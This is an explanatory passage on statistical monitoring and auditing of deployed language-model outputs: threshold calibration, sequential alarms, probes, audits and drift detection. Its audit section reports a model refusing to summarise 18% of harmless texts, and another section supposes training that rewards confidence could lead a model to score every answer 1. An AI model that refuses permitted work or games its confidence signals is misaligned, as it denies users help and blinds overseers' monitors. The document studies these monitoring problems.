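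Even if the view is sufficient, someone still has to find a way to compute the verdict, and the verdict has to arrive in time. Ferrando proves that blocking keeps a system within a rule under four assumptions:

- Every output passes through the monitor's checkpoint.
- The monitor decides on each output before its release, using an up-to-date history.
- It rejects every output that would break the rule.
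- If the check fails or takes too long, the system blocks the output.

A chat service that displays each token as soon as the model generates it violates the second assumption if the user can read token 50 while the monitor is still scoring token 40. A service that releases answers whenever the monitor times out violates the fourth.

### Choosing a threshold from labelled outputs

The 0.6 in these examples is arbitrary. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, show how to choose a threshold $\lambda$ that limits false alarms. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time the score drops below $\lambda$. The *false alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that trigger an alarm at any step, meaning their lowest score is below $\lambda$.

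One of their methods is *conformal risk control*. The operator collects past outputs with correctness labels, called the calibration set. If $n$ of them are correct and $k(\lambda)$ of those would trigger an alarm, the method picks the largest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{k(\lambda)+1}{n+1}\le\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the highest acceptable false alarm rate. With 200 correct outputs and $\epsilon=0.05$, $k$ can be at most 9. The operator sorts the lowest scores of the 200 outputs and uses the tenth smallest as the threshold. A new correct output is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined order, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is 10/201, just under 5%.

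This guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. An unlucky set could give a threshold with a false alarm rate of, say, 7%. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter calculation that keeps the rate within the limit for all but a small share $\delta$ of calibration sets. With $\delta=0.05$, only four of the 200 correct outputs may trigger an alarm, instead of nine. If the true rate were 5%, the probability of four or fewer alarms would be 2.6%, but the probability of five or fewer would be 6.2%, which exceeds $\delta$. With fewer than 59 correct outputs, the method can't certify any threshold, so the monitor never raises an alarm.

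Neither guarantee limits how many errors get through. Suppose 200 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and the monitor stops 40 of the 800 correct ones, exactly the 5% that the false alarm guarantee allows. If it also stops 100 wrong outputs, 100 of the 860 that get through are wrong, a residual risk of 11.6%. If it stops only 20 wrong outputs, the residual risk is 180/940, or 19.1%.

Schirmer and colleagues' method can limit missed errors instead. It applies the same formula to the wrong outputs in the calibration set, counting those that trigger no alarm, and picks the smallest threshold that satisfies the formula. This comes closest to enforcing "never give a wrong answer", but it only limits the share of wrong answers that pass, and only on average. It also requires labelled errors, which are scarce if the model is accurate. If 20 of 200 labelled outputs are wrong, the method can't guarantee a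 miss rate below 1/21, or about 4.8%. In their experiments, it kept missed errors within the limit, but strict limits produced many false alarms.

All of these guarantees assume that new outputs resemble the calibration set. Technically, the old and new outputs must be exchangeable, which means that the order in which they arrived carries no information. Suppose an operator calibrates a monitor on questions about billing, and customers start asking about tax. If 20% of the correct answers about tax have scores that fall below the threshold, the false alarm rate for tax questions is 20%, even if the calibration set gave a lower rate. The operator can estimate the new rate by labelling a sample of the new answers.

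Training can break the resemblance as well. Suppose a developer rewards a model for high confidence scores, which requires no gold labels. The model can earn more reward by being right more often or by putting more probability on whatever it answers. In the extreme case, every answer scores 1, so AUROC is 0.5 and a threshold of 0.6 never triggers an alarm. We can't infer from this argument how far real training would go in that direction, but a threshold chosen before such training has no guarantee afterwards, so the developer would need newly labelled outputs to choose another.

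### A test that accumulates evidence

With a single threshold, only the worst score so far matters. E-valuator, a method by Sadhuka and colleagues, instead combines the scores from all steps. It is designed for agents, which are systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions, such as searches or calculations. After each action, a separate model called a verifier scores the work so far. E-valuator then tests whether the sequence of scores looks more like those of failed runs or successful ones.

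At each step, the monitor asks how probable the new score is in a failed run and in a successful run, given the earlier scores. The ratio of these probabilities is above 1 if the score is more typical of failure. Multiplying the ratios gives a running likelihood ratio:

$$M_t=\frac{p_0(s_1,\ldots,s_t)}{p_1(s_1,\ldots,s_t)}.$$

Here $p_0$ describes the scores of failed runs and $p_1$ describes the scores of successful runs. The monitor raises an alarm when $M_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable false alarm rate. For $\alpha=0.05$, the threshold is 20.

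| Step | Ratio for this step | Running ratio | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | No |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 | No |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | No |
| 4 | 2.5 | 22.5 | Yes |

None of these scores is strong evidence of failure alone, but together they cross the limit at step four.

The limit works because the running ratio averages 1 over successful runs. Suppose the verifier gives only low and high scores, and at each step 20% of successful runs and 50% of failed runs get a low one. A low score multiplies the ratio by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and a high score multiplies it by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. For a successful run, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1. The ratio starts at 1, so its average over successful runs stays at 1. If more than 5% of those runs ever reached 20 and the monitor stopped them there, they alone would raise the average above 1, which is impossible.

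This result, called Ville's inequality, covers all steps at once, however long the run lasts. Checking each step separately doesn't give this protection, which is one reason some of the step-by-step monitors in the physics experiment raised so many false alarms.

The chance that a run with a running ratio of 22.5 will fail also depends on how common failures are, so it isn't necessarily 95%. If 20% of runs fail, the odds of failure before any scores are 1 to 4, and multiplying by 22.5 gives odds of 5.6 to 1, or an 85% chance. If only 2% of runs fail, the same ratio gives a 31% chance, so most runs stopped at that value would have succeeded.

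The limit of $1/\alpha$ bounds false alarms but not missed errors. If the verifier scores a failed run like a typical successful one, the ratios stay near or below 1 and the monitor never raises an alarm. Sadhuka and colleagues mention in a footnote that swapping the two hypotheses would bound missed errors instead. The monitor would then clear a run only when there was enough evidence of success, and would flag any run it hadn't cleared by the end. Schirmer and colleagues nevertheless say the method can control only false alarms.

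In practice, nobody knows the two distributions. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore train a classifier for each step on labelled runs, and use it to estimate the whole running ratio from all the scores so far. The simple guarantee doesn't hold for an estimated ratio. If the estimates are always twice the true running ratio, the monitor raises an alarm when the true ratio is only 10, and the bound on false alarms rises from 5% to 10%.

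They therefore replace $1/\alpha$ with a threshold based on a second set of labelled runs. For each successful run in that set, they record the highest value the estimated ratio reached, and then apply the stricter calculation described above. The false alarm guarantee holds even if the estimates are poor, though the method then catches fewer failures. But the guarantee now depends on labelled data and on new runs resembling old ones, as a simple threshold's guarantee does.

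### How E-valuator compares with simpler monitors

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six datasets of mathematics problems and other questions. The table shows their results on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. The highest false alarm rate they allowed was 40%, far more than most operators would tolerate.

| Monitor | False alarm rate | Failed runs caught |
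|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score, uncalibrated threshold | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, limit based on $1/\alpha$ | 41% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, calibrated threshold (E-valuator) | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

E-valuator caught the most failures among the monitors that stayed within the false-alarm limit. The calibrated threshold on the verifier's score had a false-alarm rate of only 12%, against a limit of 40%, so it caught fewer failures partly because it raised fewer alarms overall. Coarse scores may explain the low rate. If many runs share the lowest score, the monitor must stop all of them or none.

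They also tried recalibrating the verifier's scores to match how often runs succeeded, but this didn't keep false alarms within the limit. Suppose 900 runs score 0.09 and 81 of them succeed, while 100 runs score 0.9 and 90 of them succeed. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but stopping every run that scores below 0.1 would stop 81 of the 171 successful runs, a false alarm rate of 47%.

Stopping failed runs early also saves computation, but it lowers accuracy when the monitor stops runs that would have succeeded. On MATH, E-valuator used 84% of the tokens, and accuracy fell from 57% to 49% for this reason. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would save about as many tokens and leave accuracy at about 48%, so the monitor's advantage was small. E-valuator did best on another dataset, where it kept 90% of the original accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

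Schirmer and colleagues compared E-valuator with their simple thresholds on MATH solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral 7B, which solved 26%. All the monitors used the same scores from a 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge each step of a solution. The version of E-valuator with the $1/\alpha$ limit exceeded acceptable false alarm rates of 5% and 10% for Mistral, which confirms that estimated ratios can break the guarantee. The other monitors stayed within the acceptable rates.

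At the same level of guarantee, the simple threshold caught about as many wrong solutions as E-valuator with a calibrated threshold. It also raised alarms earlier, about halfway through the solution. But the average delay covers only the errors each monitor caught, so a monitor that catches mainly obvious errors can look faster than one that also catches subtle ones.

The two studies therefore reach different conclusions about whether the likelihood ratio is worth the extra work. They used different verifiers and mostly different tasks. A ratio should help most when the meaning of a score depends on the step or on earlier scores, which a single threshold doesn't account for. For an operator with few labelled runs, the simple threshold is the more practical starting point because it is the only value to fit.

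The choice of score made a bigger difference. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the judging model's scores with Mistral's own probability for the least likely token in each step, the share of errors caught fell from over 90% to about 50% at a false alarm limit of 30%. The token probabilities take almost no extra computation, while the judging model has to process every step. Calibration kept false alarms under control with both scores, but it couldn't catch errors that the weaker score failed to distinguish.

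### Flagging invented names as the model writes

Probes can already detect one kind of error in real time. Researchers trained linear probes to flag fabricated entities, such as names, dates and citations, in long answers from models with up to 70 billion parameters. For labels, they checked the entities in past answers with web search and marked the tokens of the fabricated ones. Producing the labels takes a lot of work, but the probe adds little computation when the model is running.

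Entities suit this kind of monitoring because each one occupies particular tokens. If a model invents a court case, the probe can flag the case's name as soon as the model writes it. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the probes had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. The probes also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, although their training labels covered only entities. Labels from one model's answers could be used to train effective probes for other models.

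The training labels don't cover every kind of false statement. A sentence that credits a real scientist with someone else's discovery contains no invented name, so a probe trained to find fabricated entities may not flag it. An operator would also need a threshold for stopping an answer, which an AUROC of 0.90 doesn't provide. The probe could raise a false alarm at any of the hundreds of tokens in a long answer, so the operator would have to calibrate the threshold on the highest fabrication score in each correct answer, as with the lowest scores above. To keep an invented name from reaching the user, the system would also have to hold back each token until the probe had scored it.

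### Scores with too few values

A threshold can separate outputs only if their scores differ. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) asked nine models yes/no questions from three datasets and had them state their confidence as a number. For each of the 25 combinations of model and dataset, the stated confidence took between 1 and 13 distinct values, with a median of six. The most common value accounted for a median of 58% of the answers.

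Suppose 15% of answers score 0.99, 58% score 0.95 and the rest score lower. An operator can set a threshold that releases the top 15% or the top 73%, but nothing in between. If the top 73% contains slightly more errors than the operator accepts, the operator has to release only the top 15% and review everything else. Releasing a random selection of the tied answers could reach any share in between, but it wouldn't pick out the ones more likely to be correct.

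When Sun and colleagues asked for scores with three decimals, the extra digits were mostly noise, and the scores separated the two classes less well in all six combinations they tested. For one model on medical questions, the average precision-recall score fell from 0.94 to 0.58, which is no better than guessing on that dataset.

Asking each model ten related questions and combining the replies with a fitted formula gave a score with a median of 228 distinct values, and the most common value covered only 3% of answers. But this method takes ten times as many calls and needs labelled examples. The combined score separated the classes better than stated confidence in only 4 of the 25 combinations, and for strong models it often worsened the trade-off between errors and released answers. Token probabilities also have many distinct values and need only one call, but seven of the nine models didn't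 provide them.

Kieback, Amadasun and colleagues (2026), in *TASR*, found an even more extreme case in a system that looks up documents. In each round, the system adds one passage, and the model answers the question and rates its confidence from 1 to 5. The model gave a 5 in 96.5% of rounds, so an operator who uses the rating to choose which answers to review can review at most 3.5% of them without reviewing them all. Requesting the rating before the answer reduced the share of 5s to 62.7%, but also made the answers less accurate. Kieback and colleagues suspect that training models to follow instructions causes the problem, though they tested no models without that training.

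They therefore used the margin between the two most probable tokens at the start of the answer. After calibration, the margin predicted correctness with an average squared error of 0.199, compared with 0.235 for the ratings and 0.246 for a constant prediction. They claim the margin separates right from wrong answers 40 times as well as the ratings do, but that figure divides a difference in nats by a difference in rating points, so the squared errors are a fairer comparison.

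Their system stops looking up passages when the model repeats its previous answer and this margin implies a more than 25% chance that the answer is correct. In one example, the model first named the wrong film, switched to the right one after the second passage and repeated it after the third, when the system stopped. Over six combinations of model and dataset, the rule used 3.13 rounds on average and scored 57.4 on word overlap with the reference answers, compared with 54.0 for always using three rounds and 60.5 for always using five.

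Both parts of the rule depend only on rounds that have already happened, so the system can enforce it exactly. Converting margins into probabilities required 100 labelled questions per model, but the 25% threshold stayed the same throughout. Most of the gain came from one model, Gemma, whose margins were large even when it was wrong. The rule is designed to save computation and doesn't limit errors, since it can accept an answer that is more likely to be wrong than right.

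## Auditing a score in deployed systems

An operator that acts on a confidence score may later have to show a customer or regulator that the system worked as described. Suppose a company says that a particular model answers its customers, that software scores each answer by its average token probability, and that every answer below 0.6 goes to a human. An auditor who arrives six months later has to check whether each of these three claims was true.

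| Audit question | What can settle it |
|---|---|
| Did the software compute the declared score on the declared model? | Stored inputs and outputs that the auditor can rerun, or a cryptographic proof |
| Did the system take the declared action? | Records of what each user received |
| Does the score still track errors? | Gold labels for some of the outputs |

A system can pass the first two checks and fail the last. It may score every answer as declared and send every low-scoring answer to a reviewer, but still score wrong answers as high as right ones.

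An auditor can check a score by running the stored prompt and answer through the model again, but the new score may not match exactly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4.1 returned slightly different log-probabilities each time it was sent the single letter "x" over two weeks. One cause is that a server processes several customers' requests together, and the other requests affect the arithmetic. A score recorded as 0.601 might come out as 0.599, so the auditor has to allow a small tolerance.

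To check how the system acted on its scores, the auditor can compare the recorded scores with what users received. But the records may leave out answers that bypassed the scoring software. The auditor can test for this by sending questions as an ordinary customer and then looking for the answers in the records. If 1% of answers bypassed the software, the chance of finding all of 500 test answers would be $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%.

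### Proving that a score was computed

If the operator won't reveal the model, a *zero-knowledge proof* could replace the rerun. This cryptographic certificate shows that a computation gave a stated result, and anyone can check it without seeing the private inputs. *LatentAudit* (Yu, Xing and Han, 2026) describes a design for one in systems that retrieve documents before answering. The score it uses measures whether the documents support the answer, not whether the answer is true.

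The software averages the hidden states of the answer's most distinctive tokens into a vector $a$, and converts the documents into a vector $d$ of the same length. The score is the Mahalanobis distance

$$D=\sqrt{(a-d)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-d)},$$

where the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much such differences usually vary in each direction. If they typically vary by 2 units along one axis and 0.5 along another, a difference of 2 units gives a distance of 1 along the more variable axis and 4 along the other. The system flags an answer if $D$ exceeds a threshold chosen on 200 labelled examples.

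On medical questions answered by Llama 3 8B, the distance had an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.948 for GPT-4o as a judge. However, Yu and colleagues created the unsupported cases by replacing the retrieved documents with contradictory ones.

The proof covers only the comparison of the distance with the threshold. It takes about 12 milliseconds to produce, whereas Yu and colleagues consider a real-time proof of the whole model run impractical. The proof doesn't show that $a$ came from the declared model. An operator could run a cheaper model, set $a$ equal to $d$ and get a valid proof that the distance is zero. The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ is also a private input, so filling it with zeros would have the same effect. The proof includes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the answer's record, but the computation it certifies doesn't derive the vectors from that record.

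The proof also doesn't show what the user received, and Yu and colleagues stress that it can't establish whether the score is any good. Its cost is unclear because the paper gives $0.0017 per query, including the proof, in one place and $1.09 to verify a single proof on the same blockchain in another.

### An audit of Apple's on-device model

In August 2026, an audit of a widely deployed model found that a confidence score anyone could obtain revealed almost nothing about errors. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested the language model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple lets app developers use on its devices. They worked on a laptop through the public programming interface, with the same access as any developer and no token probabilities or hidden states. This general model differs from the specialised versions that Apple evaluates in its technical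 report.

On 2,900 factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100 and had an AUROC of 0.47, no better than guessing at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Pandey and colleagues counted an answer as confident if the model gave it at least 80, and 67.9% of all the answers were both confident and wrong. The true rate is probably somewhat lower, because they graded by exact match, which rejects some correct answers.

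Apple's model was also asked 110 questions with a false premise, for example about something that doesn't exist. It declined to answer or challenged the premise in 31% of cases and gave a confident answer in 69%. Three other small models did so in 7% to 26%. Yet Apple's model refused to summarise 18% of 310 harmless texts, which the other models never did. On factual questions, the other models' stated confidence was no more useful than Apple's, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52.

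Pandey and colleagues then looked for other warning signs by training a classifier on 15 features that a user could see in a single answer, such as its length, readability and hedging. It separated confident correct answers from confident errors with an AUROC of only 0.55. They call this indistinguishable from chance, but the interval (0.525 to 0.571) excludes 0.5. Their test establishes that the AUROC is below 0.60, their minimum for a useful filter. A user who knows the subject can still spot an error, since none of the features measures whether the content is true.

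The next table gives AUROCs for signals that software could compute when the model writes freely. The hedging ratio compares expressions of doubt with expressions of checking in the model's written reasoning.

| Signal | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Hedging ratio | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Response length | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.75 | 0.79 |

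Only agreement worked on both tasks, but it requires generating five times as much text on a battery-powered device. Pandey and colleagues used it to withhold answers on 103 factual questions. The model answered 44 of them correctly. The filter released 29 answers, of which 24 were correct. It blocked 54 of the 59 errors but also 20 of the 44 correct answers, and 17% of the released answers were still wrong.

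Pandey and colleagues didn't record which build of the model they audited, so readers can't be sure which version the figures apply to. Most of the questions came from public benchmarks, so 67.9% isn't the error rate that users of any particular app experience. Estimating that rate requires labels for the app's own outputs.

### Estimating the error rate from a few labels

Suppose a system has produced 10,000 outputs, and its confidence scores imply that 8% of them are wrong. People label a random sample of 400 as right or wrong. If the sample's error rate is 3 percentage points higher than the scores predicted for those outputs, the estimated error rate for all 10,000 is 8% + 3%, or 11%.

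Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method, *prediction-powered inference*, in 2023. Let $f_i$ be the predicted probability that output $i$ is wrong, and let $e_j$ be 1 if labelled output $j$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. With $N$ outputs and $n$ labels, the estimated error rate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(e_j-f_j).$$

The labelled sample might contain slightly easier questions, with a predicted error rate of 7.5% and an actual rate of 10.5%. The labels alone would then give an estimate of 10.5%, but the correction would still be 3 points and the corrected estimate would still be 11%.

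The gain in precision depends on the score. Suppose the predicted error rate is 53% for 10% of outputs and 3% for the rest, an average of 8%. If the actual rates are 56% and 6%, the estimate that uses the scores has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for the 400 labels alone. Getting the same precision without the scores would take about 510 labels.

A poor score doesn't bias the estimate, but it can make it noisier. Dey and colleagues used the same correction in simulations to compare two confidence scores. Compared with using labels alone, the standard deviation of the result was 0.80 times as large with an ideal predictor, 1.00 times with an uninformative one and 1.30 times with one that pointed the wrong way.

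The labelled sample has to be random. The outputs that reviewers label in their normal work usually aren't a random sample, because reviewers see mostly low-scoring answers. If 20 of 200 labelled outputs are wrong and nobody knows how the 200 were chosen, the error rate among the 10,000 outputs they came from could be anywhere from 0.2% to 98.2%.

An auditor can still label a larger share of low-scoring answers by sampling at random within each confidence level and weighting each level's error rate by its share of all outputs. Suppose 9,000 outputs have high confidence scores and 1,000 have low ones. The auditor labels 100 from each group and finds 5 errors in the high-scoring group and 40 in the low-scoring group. The estimated overall error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40%, or 8.5%. Pooling the 200 labels without weighting would give 22.5%.

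Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, show that this works even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated, because the scores are used only to sort the outputs. In a simulation with 200 labels and GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice benchmark, the typical error of the estimate was 4.6 points when every confidence level got the same number of labels, and 2.5 points when each level got labels in proportion to its number of answers. A simple random sample of 200 would have a standard error of about 2.8 points, so using the confidence scores reduced the error slightly with proportional allocation but increased it with equal allocation.

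Active sampling also favours some outputs, but gives each one its own probability of selection. *CELEUS* (2026) favours outputs whose predicted result is most likely to be wrong, and divides each correction by the output's chance of selection. An output with a 1% chance therefore counts as 100 outputs. In benchmark tests, the method needed 54% to 62% fewer labels than earlier methods to reach the same precision.

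### When a judge model saves labels

A language model that judges answers can supply unlimited labels, but they contain errors that people have to measure. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of all outputs, a share $s$ of the correct ones and a share $\alpha$ of the wrong ones, the system's accuracy is

$$\frac{q-\alpha}{s-\alpha}.$$

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct outputs, 45% of wrong ones, and 85% of outputs overall. The system's accuracy is then (0.85 − 0.45)/(0.95 − 0.45), or 80%. Treating every accepted output as correct and every rejected one as wrong would give 85%.

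This judge is right about 87% of the time, but estimating $s$ and $\alpha$ precisely enough to use it would require almost twice as many human labels as estimating the accuracy directly from a random sample. A judge that accepts nearly everything looks accurate when most answers are correct, but it barely distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones.

Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairs of judge and judged model on each of two benchmarks. Using the judge saved human labels in 6 pairs on the text benchmark and in none on the benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when judging GPT-5.5, but auditing with it required four times as many human labels as direct sampling. The best pair, GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, saved about 31% of the labels. These figures don't count the work of running the judge or finding enough wrong answers to measure $\alpha$,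 so the real savings would be smaller.

### Checking again as labels arrive

A single audit is weak evidence of how well a score will work next month, so operators keep labelling and checking. Repeating an ordinary statistical test increases the chance of a false alarm, as does checking a solution step by step. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, reran a standard test on a rolling window after every new label, and the test raised a false alarm on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed.

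A betting test avoids this in the same way as E-valuator's alarm. For a declared error rate of 8%, the test starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it by 2.84 for every wrong answer and by 0.84 for every right one. If the declared rate is true, the multipliers average 1 (0.08 × 2.84 + 0.92 × 0.84), so by Ville's inequality the capital again has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching the alarm threshold of 20. Six errors among the first 20 labels would bring the capital to about 46 and trigger the alarm.

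*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) proposes tests that raise an alarm only when a change in the inputs makes the system substantially worse. The tests also work when labels arrive late or in batches. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add predicted labels for the unlabelled outputs. Their alarm compares a lower bound on the running error rate with an upper bound on the error rate at launch. If the upper bound was 9% and the operator tolerates 2 more percentage points, the alarm goes off when the lower bound passes 11%.

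Auditors often choose cases by following their suspicions. An auditor who notices a mistake with minutes and hours will try more unit conversions, and the resulting error rate won't describe the system as a whole. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests a different claim, that no sufficiently large group of inputs has accuracy below a set level. The auditor can choose each group after seeing earlier results and stop at any time. In some experiments, 20 labels were enough to reach a conclusion. But passing such an audit shows only that this auditor's strategy didn't find a weak group, unless the strategy is certain to find one eventually if one exists.

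### What a change reveals before labels arrive

Labels can take months to arrive. Lenders, for example, learn only later which borrowers default. Using records of 1.37 million loans, researchers tested four monitors that need no labels. The monitors tracked the inputs, the scores, the confidence levels and the entropy of the predictions. When the researchers altered the inputs, the monitors' readings changed. When they altered only which borrowers defaulted, the readings did not change at all, because none of the monitors uses default outcomes.

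A replaced model is easier to notice. Companies that rent a model usually ask for a fixed version, but the provider may compress it to save money, change its hidden instructions or update it without notice. Chauvin and colleagues detect such changes by sending the model "x", requesting a single token and recording the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. They do this ten times on each of the two dates they want to compare.

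The software averages each token's log-probability on each date. The test statistic is the absolute difference between the two dates' averages, averaged over all tokens. If one token moves from −0.50 to −0.56 and another from −2.00 to −1.90, the statistic is (0.06 + 0.10)/2, or 0.08. The software then shuffles the 20 replies between the dates many times. If only 1% of the shuffles give 0.08 or more, the change is unlikely to be random fluctuation.

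In a test on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models, the one-token method had an AUROC of 0.915 for telling altered models from originals, compared with 0.878 for tracking answers to 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for comparing longer texts. Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with the one-token method and $332 with the algebra questions. The AUROC intervals for these two methods overlap, so the difference in cost is better established than the difference in accuracy.

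Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints (the addresses through which customers reach a model) for over four months. At several providers, they found likely changes at a rate of about one or two per endpoint per year. The test doesn't distinguish a new model from new hardware or show whether answers got better or worse. It also requires log-probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints on one large marketplace return.

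An operator who knows that a model has changed still can't predict how the change affected the confidence score. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured how *fine-tuning*, which is further training on examples of a particular task, affected how well 12 scores ordered outputs by quality, for six models and three tasks. Fine-tuning made the ordering worse in 112 of the 216 combinations of score, model and task, and better in 104. The change was statistically significant in 43 of the combinations that got worse and 47 of those that got better.

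In one example, a model correctly answered that lightning can strike the same place twice, with a confidence of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it incorrectly answered that lightning never strikes the same place twice, with a confidence of 0.70. Scores can rise because an output resembles the training examples, even if the output is wrong.

The comparison with the original models may exaggerate the problem, because those models weren't yet performing the task. Between the first and last rounds of fine-tuning, the ordering worsened in 110 combinations, but significantly in only two. Even so, an operator who fine-tunes a model needs new labels to know whether the old score still works.

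### A changed system or a changed judge

If a judge model supplies the labels, an update to the judge can look like a decline in the system. Li distinguishes the two with *anchors*, a fixed set of old outputs that people have labelled and the current judge regrades at regular intervals. Because the set is fixed, the judge must have changed if its grades move away from the human labels.

Suppose the average grade for new outputs drops from 0.80 to 0.72. If the judge's grades for the anchors have also dropped by 0.08, the judge has become stricter. If the anchors' grades haven't changed, the system has probably got worse. Li runs one betting test on the new outputs and another on the anchors. The verdict is "judge" if the anchor test raises an alarm before the main test or within a set number of outputs after it. If the main test has raised an alarm and the anchor test still hasn't by the end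 of that window, the verdict is "system".

When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. When Li instead gave the judge stricter instructions, the method did so in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second dataset. In the 120 runs, the method waited up to 300 further outputs for the anchors before identifying the system as the cause.

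If the judge and the system change together, the verdict is "judge" by design, so the operator has to re-examine the system after fixing the judge. The anchors can also miss a change in how the judge grades kinds of answers that aren't in the anchor set. Averages also hide local problems in the main test. A mild decline on a single topic never triggered a test on all outputs together, but it did trigger separate tests for each topic.

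### Replacing a score and finding what it misses

Dey and colleagues propose a way to revise a score without new labels when an audit finds that it has drifted. They run a probe on new, unlabelled questions and adjust the old score to match the probe's predictions without reversing how it ranks the answers. In six tests with new subjects, tasks or difficulty levels, the squared error was 5% to 16% lower than with an adjustment fitted to old labels. But when the only change was that some puzzles were reworded, the method did worse than an adjustment fitted to labels.

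The revised score therefore needs to be checked against something other than the probe, because it will agree with the probe even where both are wrong. In one simulation, the revised score was slightly worse than the old one, with a squared error 0.0004 higher, but the probe's predictions made the error look 0.0028 lower. Using labels to correct the comparison, as in prediction-powered inference, recovered the true difference.

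Dey and colleagues use another betting test to decide whether to adopt the new score. For each labelled question, let $D$ be the new score's squared error minus the old one's, and let $B$ be the largest possible value of $D$. The test multiplies its capital by $1-sD/B$, where $s$ is a fixed stake between 0 and 1, and averages the results for five stakes. With one candidate, the operator adopts the new score if the capital reaches 20, which gives at most a 5% chance of adopting a score that is no better. With $H$ candidates, the capital must reach $20H$.

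For the model that is right 80% of the time and whose scores change from 0.9 to 0.8, a wrong answer gives $D=0.64-0.81=-0.17$, which raises the capital, and a right answer gives $D=0.04-0.01=0.03$, which lowers it. $D$ averages only $-0.01$ per question, so the capital would typically take several hundred labels to reach 20. Across 47,400 trials on stored results, the betting test adopted a better score in 43% of cases, compared with 15% for a more conventional test.

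Adjusting scores can reduce their squared error without improving decisions. In one case, a review cost a tenth as much as releasing a wrong answer, so the system released answers that scored at least 0.9. The adjustment lowered the highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516, which is below the threshold, so the share of answers released fell from 73% to zero. An operator who changes a score also has to choose the threshold again.

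The new scores of 0.8 are calibrated, but they don't distinguish the errors with minutes and hours from correct answers. Dey and colleagues look for such patterns in the *residuals*, the results (1 for right, 0 for wrong) minus the scores. Every unit conversion has a residual of −0.8 and every other question has +0.2, so the overall average is zero. The test multiplies the residuals of pairs of questions and gives more weight to similar pairs. Two conversions give +0.64 and two other questions give +0.04, so the weighted average is clearly positive. If the errors had no pattern, the products would average zero.

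The test compares only answers to different questions, because several answers to the same question tend to share mistakes. In seven simulations without hidden patterns, it raised a false alarm 4.9% to 5.9% of the time, close to the intended 5%. Its main weakness is that someone must define which questions are similar. If the definition ignores unit conversions, for example, the test can miss a pattern of errors involving them, so finding no pattern doesn't prove that no systematic errors remain.

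### What official documents ask for

Official texts on monitoring are much less specific than these methods. In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published Rao, Keller and colleagues' *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which draws on three workshops and 87 papers and divides monitoring into six categories. The closest to error detection is functionality, which covers whether a system continues to work as intended. Compliance with rules is a separate category.

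Rao and colleagues describe best practices and validated methods as "nascent". They list detecting drift as one of the difficulties, and leave open how often to monitor and how to balance automated checks with human ones. The report sets no requirements, such as a maximum error rate or a minimum number of labels. It cites a White House memorandum for federal agencies' duties on continuous monitoring.

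The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, don't apply yet. Article 15 will require an appropriate level of accuracy throughout a system's lifetime, and the instructions for use will have to state that level and the metrics used to measure it. Article 12 will require automatic logs, which could help an auditor check the declared score and action. Article 72 will require providers to collect and analyse data on performance after release, and labelled samples would be part of that data. None of these articles prescribes a confidence score or specifies how many outputs to label.
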